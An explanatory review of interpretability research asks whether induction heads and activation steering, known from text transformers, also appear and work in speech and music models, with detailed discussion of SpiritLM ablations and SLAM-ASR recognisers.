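# Do induction heads and activation steering carry over from language models to speech and music models?

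## Induction heads, steering and audio models: the basic concepts

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers identify the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour, and test their account by altering those parts. Most of this work has been on language models built on the transformer, a network design from 2017. Two of its recurring results are induction heads and activation steering. An induction head is a small mechanism that continues a sequence by copying what came next the last time the current item appeared. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal state while it runs.

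Transformers also recognise speech, synthesise voices and generate music, but findings about text models may not carry over to these uses. Sound has no natural set of discrete symbols like an alphabet. A few seconds of speech can take hundreds of symbols to represent, while the same words in writing take twenty, and some music generators do not predict a next symbol. But speech and music are also full of repetition, and many audio models contain a language model or were developed from one. Most studies that directly test whether the findings carry over date from 2025 and 2026.

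### Attention heads and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Inside a transformer, every position in the sequence has a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that, in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field,

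h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ and h′(ℓ) is the vector midway through that layer, once attention has made its addition. This running sum is the residual stream. Since it is a sum, a researcher can take out one component's contribution, or put in a vector from elsewhere, and every later layer then computes from the altered total.

An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head derives three shorter vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. The weight that position t gives to position s is

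A(t, s) = softmax over s of [ q(t) · k(s) / √d ],

where d is the length of the query vector and the softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head averages the values with these weights and writes the result into the residual stream at t. In a model that predicts the next token, a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. A head thus has two separable halves. Queries and keys determine where it reads; the value and output matrices determine what it writes.

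### The induction circuit

When a text contains the pair of tokens A B and A later appears again, an induction circuit makes B the likely next token. It does this in two steps, using attention heads in different layers.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies over the identity of the token there. The residual stream at B now holds B itself and a mark that amounts to "preceded by A".
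2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query at the second A that matches this mark. It therefore attends to B, reads B's identity, and writes an update that raises B's logit, the score from which the model computes the probability of B coming next.

The rule holds whatever A and B are, so it works on pairs that never occurred in training. It also needs two layers, because nothing at B's position connects B with A until the previous-token head has run. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) note in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that one-layer models have no induction heads.

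Nothing in these steps is specific to language. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) produced the circuit by training on synthetic data alone. Each input listed pairs of items and labels, then repeated one of the items, and the model had to supply its label. For a simplified two-layer transformer that starts from zero weights, they proved that the weights stay within a 19-dimensional space throughout training, however large the model. Only three of those dimensions ended up mattering. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the final item attend to the label that carries a matching item, and one outputs that label. When they let only those three change, the circuit formed slightly sooner. They also proved that, under these conditions, formation time grows with the square of the context length. If anything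 similar holds in full-sized models, long audio sequences would make the circuit slower to learn.

### The prefix-matching score

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties, both measured on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head shows *prefix matching* if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and *copying* if its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. They use random tokens because the next word in real text can be guessed in other ways, so a head could attend to a plausible word without matching anything.

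The usual score covers only prefix matching. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, draw 50 random tokens r₁ … r₅₀, append a second copy r′₁ … r′₅₀, and compute for each head

S = (1/50) · Σ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁), for i from 1 to 50,

where a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁) is the attention weight from a token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. They average S over 1,000 random sequences. A head that always attends to the right place scores 1. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, use a variant with four copies, and in the language model Llama-3-8B they found that about 3% of heads score 0.3 or more, with some as high as 0.98.

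A high score does not prove that a head copies, because the score measures only where the head attends, not what it writes. A head can attend to B and write something unrelated, or even lower B's probability, as some copy-suppressing heads in language models are known to do. A head can also score perfectly without matching any tokens. If the repeated passage is always exactly 50 tokens long, a head only has to attend 49 places back every time. Varying the passage length prevents this, which matters for music because bars of equal length make fixed distances informative in themselves. Crosbie and Shutova accordingly call the score a proxy and say that identifying a true induction head requires mechanistic verification.

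### What induction heads do in language models

The case for induction heads began with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from its input without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the fall in loss, or prediction error, between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. They followed 34 transformers through training and found that most of this ability developed in a short window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, at the same time as the induction heads formed. They also changed the architecture so that a single layer could perform both steps. As Barez and colleagues recount, one-layer models then developed in-context learning, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models developed it earlier than they otherwise would.

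The 2022 paper rated the strength of its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. For small models made only of attention layers, it rated the evidence as strong and causal, since removing the heads removed much of the ability. For large models with MLPs, it rated the evidence as medium and correlational, which later summaries often omit.

Crosbie and Shutova later ablated heads in larger models. They gave Llama-3-8B ten labelled examples of letter strings, some with a repeating pattern and some without, and had it label another. The intact model was right 91.3% of the time. Disabling the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered accuracy to 59.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while disabling as many random heads in the same layers lowered it to 85.9%. When they instead blocked only the high-scoring heads' attention to tokens that had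 followed tokens similar to the current one, accuracy fell to 65.3%. In the larger InternLM2-20B, disabling the top 1% of heads lowered accuracy about half as much.

Yin and Steinhardt argued that function-vector heads, not induction heads, explain such results. A function-vector head outputs a compact code for the task that the examples demonstrate. To find these heads, they averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task and inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers. A head scores highly if the insertion restores the right answer. Across 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the two sets of heads barely overlapped, but their scores were correlated, so removing one kind tends to damage the other. When they removed induction heads but kept the strongest function-vector heads, models above a billion parameters lost about as much few-shot accuracy as they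 did when random heads were removed. Removing function-vector heads but keeping the strongest induction heads reduced accuracy severely. Induction heads mattered more for the 2022 measure, the fall in loss along the text, in all but the smallest models, though the margin shrank as models grew.

The letter-string results still carry some weight, because those tasks are closer to bare pattern matching than the word tasks Yin and Steinhardt used, and blocking a specific attention pattern is more precise than removing a head. But the blocked positions included the answer labels, which function-vector heads could also be attending to. The evidence for induction heads is clearer on purely sequential tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that learned to predict synthetic token sequences from context. Setting every induction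 head to zero reduced the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model kept a small part of its accuracy. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

By late 2026, the same split between function-vector heads and induction heads had appeared in other model designs. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary transformer with one that gained layers during training and one that runs the same layers repeatedly. In all three, disabling function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more, while disabling induction heads did more to weaken the fall in prediction loss along the text. The broad 2022 claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models therefore no longer holds for few-shot tasks. The narrower claim that they copy and continue sequences,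 and help prediction late in a long context, still holds. Continuing a melody seems closer to what induction heads do in text, and learning a new task from a few spoken examples seems closer to what function-vector heads do.

### Ablation, patching, probes and sparse autoencoders

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and measuring what the model can no longer do. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero, but this can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, so many researchers substitute the component's average output. Barez and colleagues define a component's necessity as 1 minus the ratio of performance without it to performance with it, and recommend comparing the result with that for random components of matched size. A small drop in performance is hard to interpret because transformers often have redundant routes to the same output.

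Activation patching transplants an internal activation from one run of the model into another. If input x₁ produces one behaviour and x₂ another, and M scores the behaviour, the share that a transplant from x₂ into x₁ recovers is

[ M(patched) − M(x₁) ] / [ M(x₂) − M(x₁) ].

A value near 1 means the transplanted activation carries most of the difference, and a value near 0 means it carries almost none.

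A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's frozen activations, for instance to tell from one layer whether a chord is major or minor. An accurate probe shows that the information is present and easy to read out, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention such as patching.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ, where nearly all the strengths fᵢ are zero. A single direction, or feature, often corresponds to something a person can name, whereas a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Features can also be used for steering, with mixed results. They did poorly against simple baselines on AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, brought them close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but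 only after using supervision to choose and label the features.

### Steering with contrastive activation addition

The steering method that audio researchers have borrowed most often is contrastive activation addition (CAA). It requires two sets of inputs, one with a property and one without it, say cheerful and neutral sentences. The steering vector is the difference between the mean activations at a chosen layer,

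v = mean(h | property present) − mean(h | property absent),

and while the model runs, the researcher replaces h with h + αv. The number α sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the other way. An earlier method took the difference from a single pair of prompts and added it at the first token position. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) instead uses hundreds of pairs, so that accidental differences between sentences average out, and adds the vector at every position after the prompt.

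Even in language models, steering has known limits. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) found that when steering works, it makes the text less fluent, often through repetition, and that it works far less well on models tuned to follow instructions. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two models from Google's Gemma family. No activation-steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than a written prompt without greater side effects. A vector that works on one kind of input may fail on another, as Barez and colleagues point out, and even one that works on every input does not explain how the model produces the behaviour.

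### How models represent sound

Digital audio contains tens of thousands of numbers per second, too many for a transformer to process one at a time. Audio models therefore start from a compressed form of the signal, and which interpretability tests make sense depends on the form used.

Speech recognisers commonly use spectrogram frames. The software cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows, often 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart, and records how much energy each frequency band holds. Each frame is a continuous vector, not a token from a fixed vocabulary. To produce discrete speech units, a separate speech model turns the recording into activations, a clustering algorithm sorts these into a few hundred groups, and each stretch of sound is replaced by the number of its group. The units keep most of what a speaker says but lose much of how the voice sounds.

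Codec tokens keep enough detail to rebuild the sound. A neural codec compresses the waveform, rounds the result to the nearest entry in a learned codebook, then encodes the leftover error with further codebooks, so each time step has several tokens. At 50 steps a second and four codebooks, half a minute of music takes 6,000 tokens. Some generators skip the rounding and work on the compressed vectors, called continuous latents. Symbolic music formats, such as MIDI and ABC notation, store a tune as a list of notes and durations instead of sound, and a transformer can process this list much as it processes text.

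The definition of an induction head assumes that tokens can recur exactly, as they do in score text and speech units. Codec tokens meet this condition only partly, because the same note played twice can yield different codes. It is also unclear whether "the current token" means one code or all the codes at a time step. Two spectrogram frames or continuous latents are hardly ever identical, so researchers would have to look for a looser match, like the one Olsson and colleagues proposed for text, in which a head completes a pattern when the current token is only similar to an earlier one.

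The models themselves fall into four families.

- **Encoder-decoder recognisers**, such as OpenAI's Whisper, have an encoder that processes the whole spectrogram and a decoder that writes the transcript token by token, attending both to the encoder's output and to its own earlier words.
- **Language models with a speech encoder** receive sound through an adapter, a small network that converts the encoder's output into vectors of the size the language model takes as input. Developers often leave the language model's weights untouched.
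- **Token-predicting generators** write speech units, codec tokens or score text one step after another. Meta's music generator MusicGen belongs here, as do many text-to-speech systems.
- **Diffusion and flow-matching generators** start from random noise and refine a whole passage over a series of steps.

Generators that predict tokens are the most similar to language models, and the definition of an induction circuit applies to them unchanged. Diffusion models usually let every position attend to every other, including later ones, so copying what came next has no clear counterpart in them. They can still be steered by adding a vector to their activations, but the researcher must also choose at which refinement steps to add it.

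### Three tests of transfer

The statement that a mechanism or method "transfers" to audio can mean three different things.

*Presence* is the weakest evidence that a mechanism carries over. It means that some heads in the audio model score highly on prefix matching and also copy, or that a probe can predict tempo or accent from a layer's activations. Either score needs a baseline, such as the same network with random weights.

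Showing *causation* requires an intervention. Removing the heads should harm the behaviour more than removing the same number of other heads from the same layers, or patching in an activation should transfer the behaviour. The presence of induction heads does not guarantee either result. Sabry and Belz (2025) showed this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* by pretraining language models of up to a billion parameters on text mixed with short strings of random tokens, each repeated once. The added strings reliably raised induction-head activity but did not consistently improve few-shot performance. At a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on one of the two groups of tasks. Ablation also hurt the natural-text models most in relative terms, so they depended more on their induction heads despite having less training on copying.

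*Advantage* means that using the mechanism works better than something simpler. Yang and colleagues included two comparisons that audio studies could copy, an ordinary prompt and a random control. The random control shuffles the training examples between the two sets before taking the difference of means, so that the vector no longer corresponds to the concept. If this vector shifts the output nearly as far as the original, the concept had little to do with the effect. Many audio models don't accept free-form instructions, so a fair comparison for them may be a reference recording, a decoding setting or a filter on the output. Macocco and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning were better than steering at adding a concept but worse at removing one, in their case toxic language, so steering may be more useful for suppressing something. Unlike a prompt, steering also has a strength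 that the user can adjust by degrees.

Passing one of these tests is only weak evidence of passing the others. A steering vector can outperform a prompt even when its developers don't know which circuit it acts on. Researchers may also map a circuit well and find that they can't use it to control the model.

### Inherited and newly learned mechanisms

An audio model may have inherited its induction heads from a language model or learned them from speech or music. Meta built SpiritLM, a model of mixed text and speech, by further training a language model that already knew text. Its induction heads may have survived from the text stage, in which case they would show that a circuit learned on words also works on speech units. When a developer attaches a speech encoder to a frozen language model, the induction heads are certainly inherited, since the language model's weights never changed. Induction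 heads in a small transformer trained only on musical scores would show that music alone is enough to produce the circuit.

The newly learned kind is better evidence that the mechanism is general. Muşat and colleagues showed that text is unnecessary in principle, but not every kind of data works. Barez and colleagues cite experiments on synthetic sequences in which in-context learning emerged only when items came in bursts and many of them were rare overall. Music with recurring motifs plausibly has both properties, but it is less clear that a stream of codec tokens does.

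Researchers can test whether a head's behavior came from text training or audio training by scoring the same heads before and after audio training, or by training an identical network on audio from random weights. Several well-known models are hard to classify this way. MusicGen's generator learned from codec tokens, but its text prompts pass through an encoder pretrained on text, so a direction for "jazz" could come partly from both kinds of training. Whisper's decoder was never trained on text alone, but it learned to produce transcripts, so any induction heads it contains learned to copy words.

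## Induction heads in a speech language model that learns text-to-speech from examples

Some speech language models can learn to read aloud from examples in the prompt. Given a written sentence and a recording of it, they will speak the next written sentence. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether induction heads contribute to this ability. It found heads in SpiritLM, Meta's model of mixed text and speech, that match earlier tokens in both kinds of input. Removing those heads impaired the model's ability to read aloud far more than removing random heads did. This is good evidence that the heads matter for the task, but weaker evidence that they work by copying.

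### SpiritLM and its speech units

In *SPIRIT LM*, Nguyen, Muller and colleagues (2024) continued training Llama-2-7B, a text model with 7 billion parameters, on text, speech and a mixture of the two. They made the mixture from recordings with time-aligned transcripts, switching between text and speech at word boundaries, so a sentence could begin as text and continue as speech. The basic recipe did not pair sentences with recordings of the same words, so the resulting model, SpiritLM, has to learn text-to-speech from the prompt.

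The speech part of the vocabulary has 501 units, which come from a speech model called HuBERT. HuBERT produces 25 units per second, so each one covers 40 milliseconds. Pouw and colleagues give 25 milliseconds, apparently mistaking the rate for a duration. This error does not affect their measurements, but it does affect how much speech a single match represents. SpiritLM merges consecutive repeats, so its units cover more than 40 milliseconds on average. Nguyen and colleagues equate about 4,000 tokens with 200 seconds of speech, or roughly 50 milliseconds per token. One unit is a fraction of a syllable, and the spoken word "stop" takes 17.

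SpiritLM turns units back into sound with a vocoder, a separate network that generates the waveform. The vocoder predicts how long each unit should last and produces speech in one of four preset voices.

### The prompts and the measures

With one demonstration, the prompt has four parts:

1. a marker for text, then "the boy judged the adult" and the word "stop";
2. a marker for speech, then the units for the same sentence spoken aloud, followed by the units for a spoken "stop";
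3. a marker for text, then the target sentence, "a secretary forgets a cousin", and "stop";
4. a marker for speech, after which the model has to produce the target as speech units.

The sentences come from PRIME-LM, a collection of controlled pairs for studying how one sentence influences the next. In its baseline condition, Core, the demonstration and the target share no words, differ in verb tense, and are not similar in meaning. Each of the other conditions adds one kind of overlap, such as the same nouns or a verb with a related meaning. Pouw and colleagues combined 100 targets with ten sets of demonstrations and four arrangements of active and passive sentences, which gives 4,000 prompts for each condition with a fixed number of demonstrations. They synthesised the demonstrations in two voices and got very similar results with both.

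Pouw and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe the model's speech and compared the transcript with the target text in two ways. Word error rate (WER) counts wrong, missing and inserted words as a share of the words in the target. Content word recall is the percentage of the target's content words that appear in the transcript, ignoring their endings. They added recall because SpiritLM often got a function word or a verb ending wrong while saying the right nouns and verbs.

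### What changes the model's reading

SpiritLM read the target clearly better with one demonstration than with none. A second helped a little more, and further ones did not. This happened in the Core condition, so the demonstrations did not need to contain any of the target's words. Still, WER fell when the demonstration used the same function words as the target or was the same sentence, and content word recall improved when the two shared nouns. Similarity in meaning made no difference. Passive targets had lower WER than active ones whether or not the demonstration was also passive, but they did not have higher content word recall, so the advantage came mainly from function words such as "by".

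Pouw and colleagues also altered the sound of the demonstrations. Doubling their speed made the model's reading much less accurate. Halving it had little effect, though accuracy improved slightly in some cases with one demonstration. The model also imitated the speed, speaking more slowly after one slow demonstration and clearly faster after three fast ones. Flattening the pitch of the demonstrations affected neither accuracy nor the pitch of the output. Reducing their loudness from about 67 to 30 decibels did not affect accuracy either, and it changed the output's loudness slightly with one synthetic voice and not at all with the other.

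The pitch result probably reflects the speech units more than in-context learning. When Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt recordings from SpiritLM's units, the pitch error was 0.40 for the basic version, which Pouw and colleagues used, and 0.16 for a second version with extra tokens for pitch and style. Most of the difference between normal and flattened pitch may never have reached the language model, and the basic version has no pitch tokens to imitate it with. Repeating the experiment on the second version would show whether SpiritLM can copy pitch when its tokens represent it.

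Slower speech usually produces more units per word, so the units carry some information about speaking rate. The language model doesn't output durations, so it can imitate a speed only through the number and choice of units it generates, which the vocoder then turns into sound of a certain length.

Fast demonstrations may also have hurt accuracy because they contain less for the model to learn from, which is a simpler explanation than the one Pouw and colleagues propose. At double speed, a 40-millisecond unit covers what would normally be 80 milliseconds of speech, so HuBERT may miss short sounds. Pouw and colleagues confirmed that the version of Whisper they used transcribes fast speech as well as normal speech, but that checks the scoring, not the units the model received. The units lose some content even at normal speed. Nguyen and colleagues found that rebuilding recordings from them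 raised WER from 16.2% to 23.4%. Converting the fast demonstrations into units and back, then transcribing them, would show how much of the text the units preserve.

### Scoring heads separately for speech and text

To find candidate induction heads, Pouw and colleagues adapted the prefix-matching score to ordinary prompts. For each token tᵢ they looked for an earlier copy of it, tⱼ, and recorded how much attention the head paid to the token just after that copy. They did this separately for speech and text:

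S(speech) = (1/N) · Σ a(tᵢ → tⱼ₊₁), over all speech tokens tᵢ with an earlier copy tⱼ,

where N is the number of speech tokens. The text score is the same sum over text tokens, divided by their number. For comparison, they also computed how much attention each head paid to a randomly chosen earlier token. They averaged the scores over 120 prompts with two demonstrations, at normal, fast and slow speed, all built around a single target sentence.

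Real prompts vary the distance between copies, unlike a random passage of fixed length. But few tokens in these prompts repeat in an informative way. In the example above, the repeated words in the text are the articles and "stop". In the speech, "stop" is probably the longest passage that recurs exactly, if its units are the same each time, as they are in Nguyen and colleagues' prompts. Many other matches will be single units that recur by chance because the vocabulary is small. A head could therefore score well by tracking the layout of the prompt.

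Heads can also look like induction heads only on few-shot prompts. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes heads in the language model GPT-J that attended to the answers in the examples, much as an induction head would, but did not show the induction pattern on random repeated tokens. Pouw and colleagues guarded against this by also running the standard test on random text tokens, random speech tokens and a mixture of the two. Similar heads scored high each time. So although they selected heads by their prompt scores, most of those heads are probably real prefix matchers.

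Pouw and colleagues took the 50 of SpiritLM's 1,024 heads with the highest speech scores and the 50 with the highest text scores. The two lists had 25 heads in common. Chance alone would give two or three, so much of the matching does not depend on whether the tokens are text or sound. The researchers call the other 25 heads on each list unique to speech or to text. That label depends on the cut-off, since a head ranked 10th for speech and 51st for text counts as unique to speech.

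### The ablation results

Pouw and colleagues then set the output of each group of heads to zero and ran the prompts again. They plot the resulting scores and describe the differences in the text without giving numbers.

| Heads removed | Number | Effect on reading accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest speech scores | 50 | Substantial drop |
| Highest text scores | 50 | Substantial drop |
| On the speech list only | 25 | Drop about as large |
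| On the text list only | 25 | Smaller drop |
| Most attention to random earlier tokens | 50 | Slight improvement |
| Random other heads | 50 | Small drop |

Removing 25 speech-only heads did far more harm than removing 50 random heads. Removing 50 heads that spread their attention over many earlier tokens slightly improved the model's performance on the task, and Pouw and colleagues suggest that these heads distract the model with irrelevant context. The random heads would have been a stronger control if Pouw and colleagues had drawn them from the same layers as the prefix-matching heads, as Crosbie and Shutova did for text.

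Pouw and colleagues write in the abstract that the ablation "completely removes" in-context learning, but in the results they describe a substantial drop. To support the stronger wording, they would have to show that the ablated model does no better with demonstrations than the intact model does without any. They compare it only with the intact model given the same demonstrations. The difference matters because some ability can survive ablation, as it did in the largest model in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*.

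It is also unclear whether the ablated model lost the ability to learn from examples or the ability to speak. WER rises if the model no longer picks up the task of reading the target, but also if it produces babble. Speech units recur constantly, so heads that follow recurring units could help SpiritLM produce intelligible speech even without examples. This would also explain why the speech-only heads mattered more than the text-only ones, since the output is all speech. Pouw and colleagues report ablations only for prompts with demonstrations. Having the ablated model continue a spoken sentence without examples would separate the two explanations. If its speech stayed intelligible, the loss would be specific to in-context learning.

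### Whether the heads copy

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by both prefix matching and copying. Pouw and colleagues measured only prefix matching, and they acknowledge that the score is a proxy. They showed that heads with high prefix-matching scores are necessary for good performance on these prompts, which is compatible with copying but does not establish it.

Some of the damage may instead come from function-vector heads, which encode the task that the examples demonstrate. Yin and Steinhardt compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models, including Llama-2-7B, the text model inside SpiritLM. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the two groups overlapped more as more heads were removed. Pouw and colleagues removed the top 5% of induction heads, so they may well have removed some function-vector heads too. Yin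 and Steinhardt controlled for this overlap by sparing the strongest function-vector heads, but no one has repeated the ablation on SpiritLM with that control.

The Core condition gives another reason to doubt that literal copying explains the result. The target's words never occur in the demonstrations, so the model has no recording of them to copy and has to turn the written target into sound. Copying could still help with the spoken "stop", or with sounds that the target shares with the demonstrations.

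A looser kind of induction, which matches a spoken word to its written form, could do more. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, examined similar models built on Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. In the middle layers, they could decode the written form of a word from the activations at its speech units, although no one had trained the models to transcribe. For 62% of spoken words in one Llama-based model, the correct word was among the ten most likely candidates in at least one layer. If SpiritLM represents speech in the same way, then after the model has spoken "secretary", a head could find the written "secretary" in the prompt and attend to the next written word, "forgets", which the model has to say next. Pouw and colleagues' score cannot detect such a head, because it counts only identical tokens, and a speech unit is never identical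 to a text token. Neither team looked for heads of this kind.

### Token matches as an explanation

Pouw and colleagues suggest that their behavioural and ablation results have a common cause. They propose that demonstrations help when they give induction heads more tokens to match. A demonstration that shares words with the target offers more matches, and so does slow speech, which contains relatively more repeated units than fast speech. In support, they show that the heads with the highest speech scores put more total attention on matching speech units when the demonstrations are slow. They present the idea as a hypothesis for future work.

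The evidence on shared words fits the induction-head explanation well, especially when the demonstration and the target are the same sentence, because the model could then replay the units it has just received. The evidence on speed is less clear. Slow demonstrations offer more matches than normal ones, yet they hardly improved accuracy. Each extra demonstration also adds matches, but performance stopped rising after two. Pouw and colleagues also compared summed attention without dividing by the number of tokens, so longer recordings would raise the total even if the heads behaved the same way.

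The hypothesis could be tested by removing the induction heads and rerunning the existing prompts. If shared words help by giving those heads something to copy, removing them should shrink the advantage of shared words over the Core condition. It should also weaken the imitation of speaking rate, if that depends on matches too. If both effects survived, they would need another explanation.

### Heads inherited from the text model

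Pouw and colleagues also ran the random-token test on Llama-2-7B, which generally scored higher than SpiritLM. They suggest that training on speech may have weakened induction, but say this needs checking. Llama's scores also suggest that much of the mechanism was in place before SpiritLM was trained on speech.

Other work also suggests that these models benefit from starting with a pretrained text model. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second copy of SpiritLM from random weights on the same data. After 25,000 steps, the version that started from Llama 2 identified the intent of spoken commands from examples with more than 75% accuracy, while the copy was below 20%. Sternberg and colleagues started from a pretrained text model and interleaved a third of the training data. The resulting model had the correct written word among its top ten candidates for 49% of spoken words, compared with 2%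 for a model trained the same way from random weights.

Text circuits that remain after speech training do not necessarily work as well on speech. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026) traced how SpiritLM completes factual statements such as "The capital of Italy is". The researchers added noise to the subject of the sentence, then restored one internal activation at a time to see which ones brought back the answer. With written prompts, the important activations were almost the same as in Llama 2. With spoken prompts, the effects were much weaker and more spread out, though still detectable around the subject. Half of the heads on Pouw and colleagues' speech list were also on the text list, so matching repeated tokens may carry over to speech more readily than recalling facts. However, one study measured attention scores and the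 other measured causal effects on the answer, and a high attention score is easier to achieve than a causal effect.

The 25 speech-only heads are the ones SpiritLM most likely learned from sound. But if they already matched repeated text in Llama 2, speech training only redirected them. Pouw and colleagues leave a systematic comparison of the two models to future work.

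## Induction heads of a frozen text model at work in speech recognition

Unlike SpiritLM, SLAM-ASR speech recognisers contain a frozen language model, so any induction heads in it came from text. In *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026) found that all three SLAM-ASR recognisers they tested use induction heads to transcribe speech. Cutting ten of these heads off from the audio raised one recogniser's word error rate (WER) by only one or two percentage points but pushed another's above 50%.

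### A recogniser with one trained part

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced the design in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for LLM with Strong ASR Capacity*. A speech encoder feeds a language model through an adapter, here called a projector, and only the projector learns. The encoder produces 50 vectors per second, the software joins every five neighbours into one long vector z, and the projector computes, leaving out constant terms,

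e = W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · z),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result e is a speech embedding. Each one covers 100 milliseconds, so a word usually takes several. The language model receives these embeddings along with a short instruction to transcribe, then writes the transcript token by token.

Fedorchenko and Alumäe combined the encoder of OpenAI's Whisper with three language models: Llama 3.2-3B from Meta, Gemma 2-2B from Google and Ministral 3-3B from Mistral. For each model, they trained a projector on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, using three random seeds. The nine resulting recognisers had word error rates between 3.0% and 4.0% on clean speech.

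### How transcription becomes induction

The language model's existing knowledge of language, the usual explanation for SLAM-ASR's success, does not explain how the model can use vectors that were absent from its training. Fedorchenko and Alumäe propose that the speech embeddings act as a rough, stretched-out copy of the transcript. The model's context would then contain the same text twice, first as speech embeddings and again as the model's own output, and an induction head could continue the second copy from the first.

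For example, if "good" lasts 0.3 seconds and "morning" lasts 0.4 seconds in a recording of "good morning", the projector produces three embeddings for the first word, g₁ g₂ g₃, and four for the second, m₁ m₂ m₃ m₄. In this example, the model has just written "good".

1. While the model was reading the audio, a previous-token head copied information from each position to the next. The residual stream at m₁ therefore holds the sound of "morning" and a mark that amounts to "preceded by good".
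2. At the written "good", an induction head forms a query that matches this mark. It attends to m₁, reads what is there, and raises the logit of "morning".

In text, the head would attend from the second "good" to the word after the first one. Here the first "good" is audio, so the head attends from the word just written to the audio of the next word.

The stretching complicates this account because the embeddings g₂ and g₃ also follow a piece of "good", so a head that matched only the previous position would attend to them as well as to m₁. Repeated words are another difficulty. In "the cat chased the dog", the second "the" matches two places in the audio, so the head needs more context, or some record of how far the transcript has got, to choose "dog" over "cat". Fedorchenko and Alumäe did not examine repeated words separately.

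It is also uncertain how closely the speech embeddings resemble text. In *Performance Evaluation of SLAM-ASR*, Kumar, Thorbecke and colleagues (2024) used a different encoder and language model. They replaced each speech embedding with the nearest token in the language model's vocabulary and got mostly gibberish. When they also fine-tuned the language model with LoRA, some spoken words became recognisable in the tokens, as in "Yess" and "Five Five". The speech embeddings are thus not simply the token embeddings of a transcript, at least at the input. But induction heads read the residual stream several layers later, and the layers in between could make the representations of speech and text more similar. Sternberg and colleagues found something like this in their speech language models, whose middle layers held the written forms of spoken words.

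*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) compares how language models represent the same question when it is spoken and when it is written, and concludes that similar representations do not guarantee the same answer. So even if speech and text representations were closely similar, researchers would still have to intervene on the induction heads to find out whether they contribute to transcription.

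### Blocking ten heads

Fedorchenko and Alumäe chose the heads using text alone. They computed the usual prefix-matching score on 40 sequences of random tokens and took the ten highest-scoring heads in each language model. Every repeated passage was 50 tokens long, so the list may include heads that only attend to a token a fixed distance back. Such heads would help little in transcription, where the distance between a written word and its audio varies, so including them would probably weaken the measured effect.

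The researchers then stopped these heads from attending to the speech embeddings by setting the attention scores for those positions to minus infinity before the softmax. The heads could still attend to the instruction and to the words already written. This intervention is narrower than the ablation by Pouw and colleagues. The random heads came from the same layers. The figures below are WERs on 300 clean recordings, and the ranges cover the three seeds.

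| Language model | Intact | Ten induction heads blocked | Ten random heads blocked (mean of 10 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.3–3.6% | 7.1–8.3% | 3.3–3.6% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 3.8–4.0% | 23.2–53.5% | 4.0–4.2% |
| Ministral 3-3B | 3.0–3.4% | 3.9–5.5% | 3.1–3.4% |

Blocking the induction heads did more harm than blocking random heads in every case. This is causal evidence that heads formed on text help to transcribe speech. Their weights stayed fixed while the projector learned to produce vectors that they and the rest of the model could use.

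Llama still got more than nine words in ten right with these heads blocked, and Ministral lost very little accuracy, so other heads must be able to supply most of the same information. Gemma lost more, partly because it has few heads, so the ten blocked heads were about 5% of its total, compared with 1.5% in Llama and 1.2% in Ministral. Blocking the same percentage in each model would have been fairer.

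The spread among the three Gemma versions is harder to explain. They contain the same frozen language model, and hence the same induction heads, and their WERs before blocking are nearly identical. Only the projectors differ, yet one version had more than twice the WER of another after blocking. Apparently, projectors that work equally well can depend on the induction heads to very different degrees.

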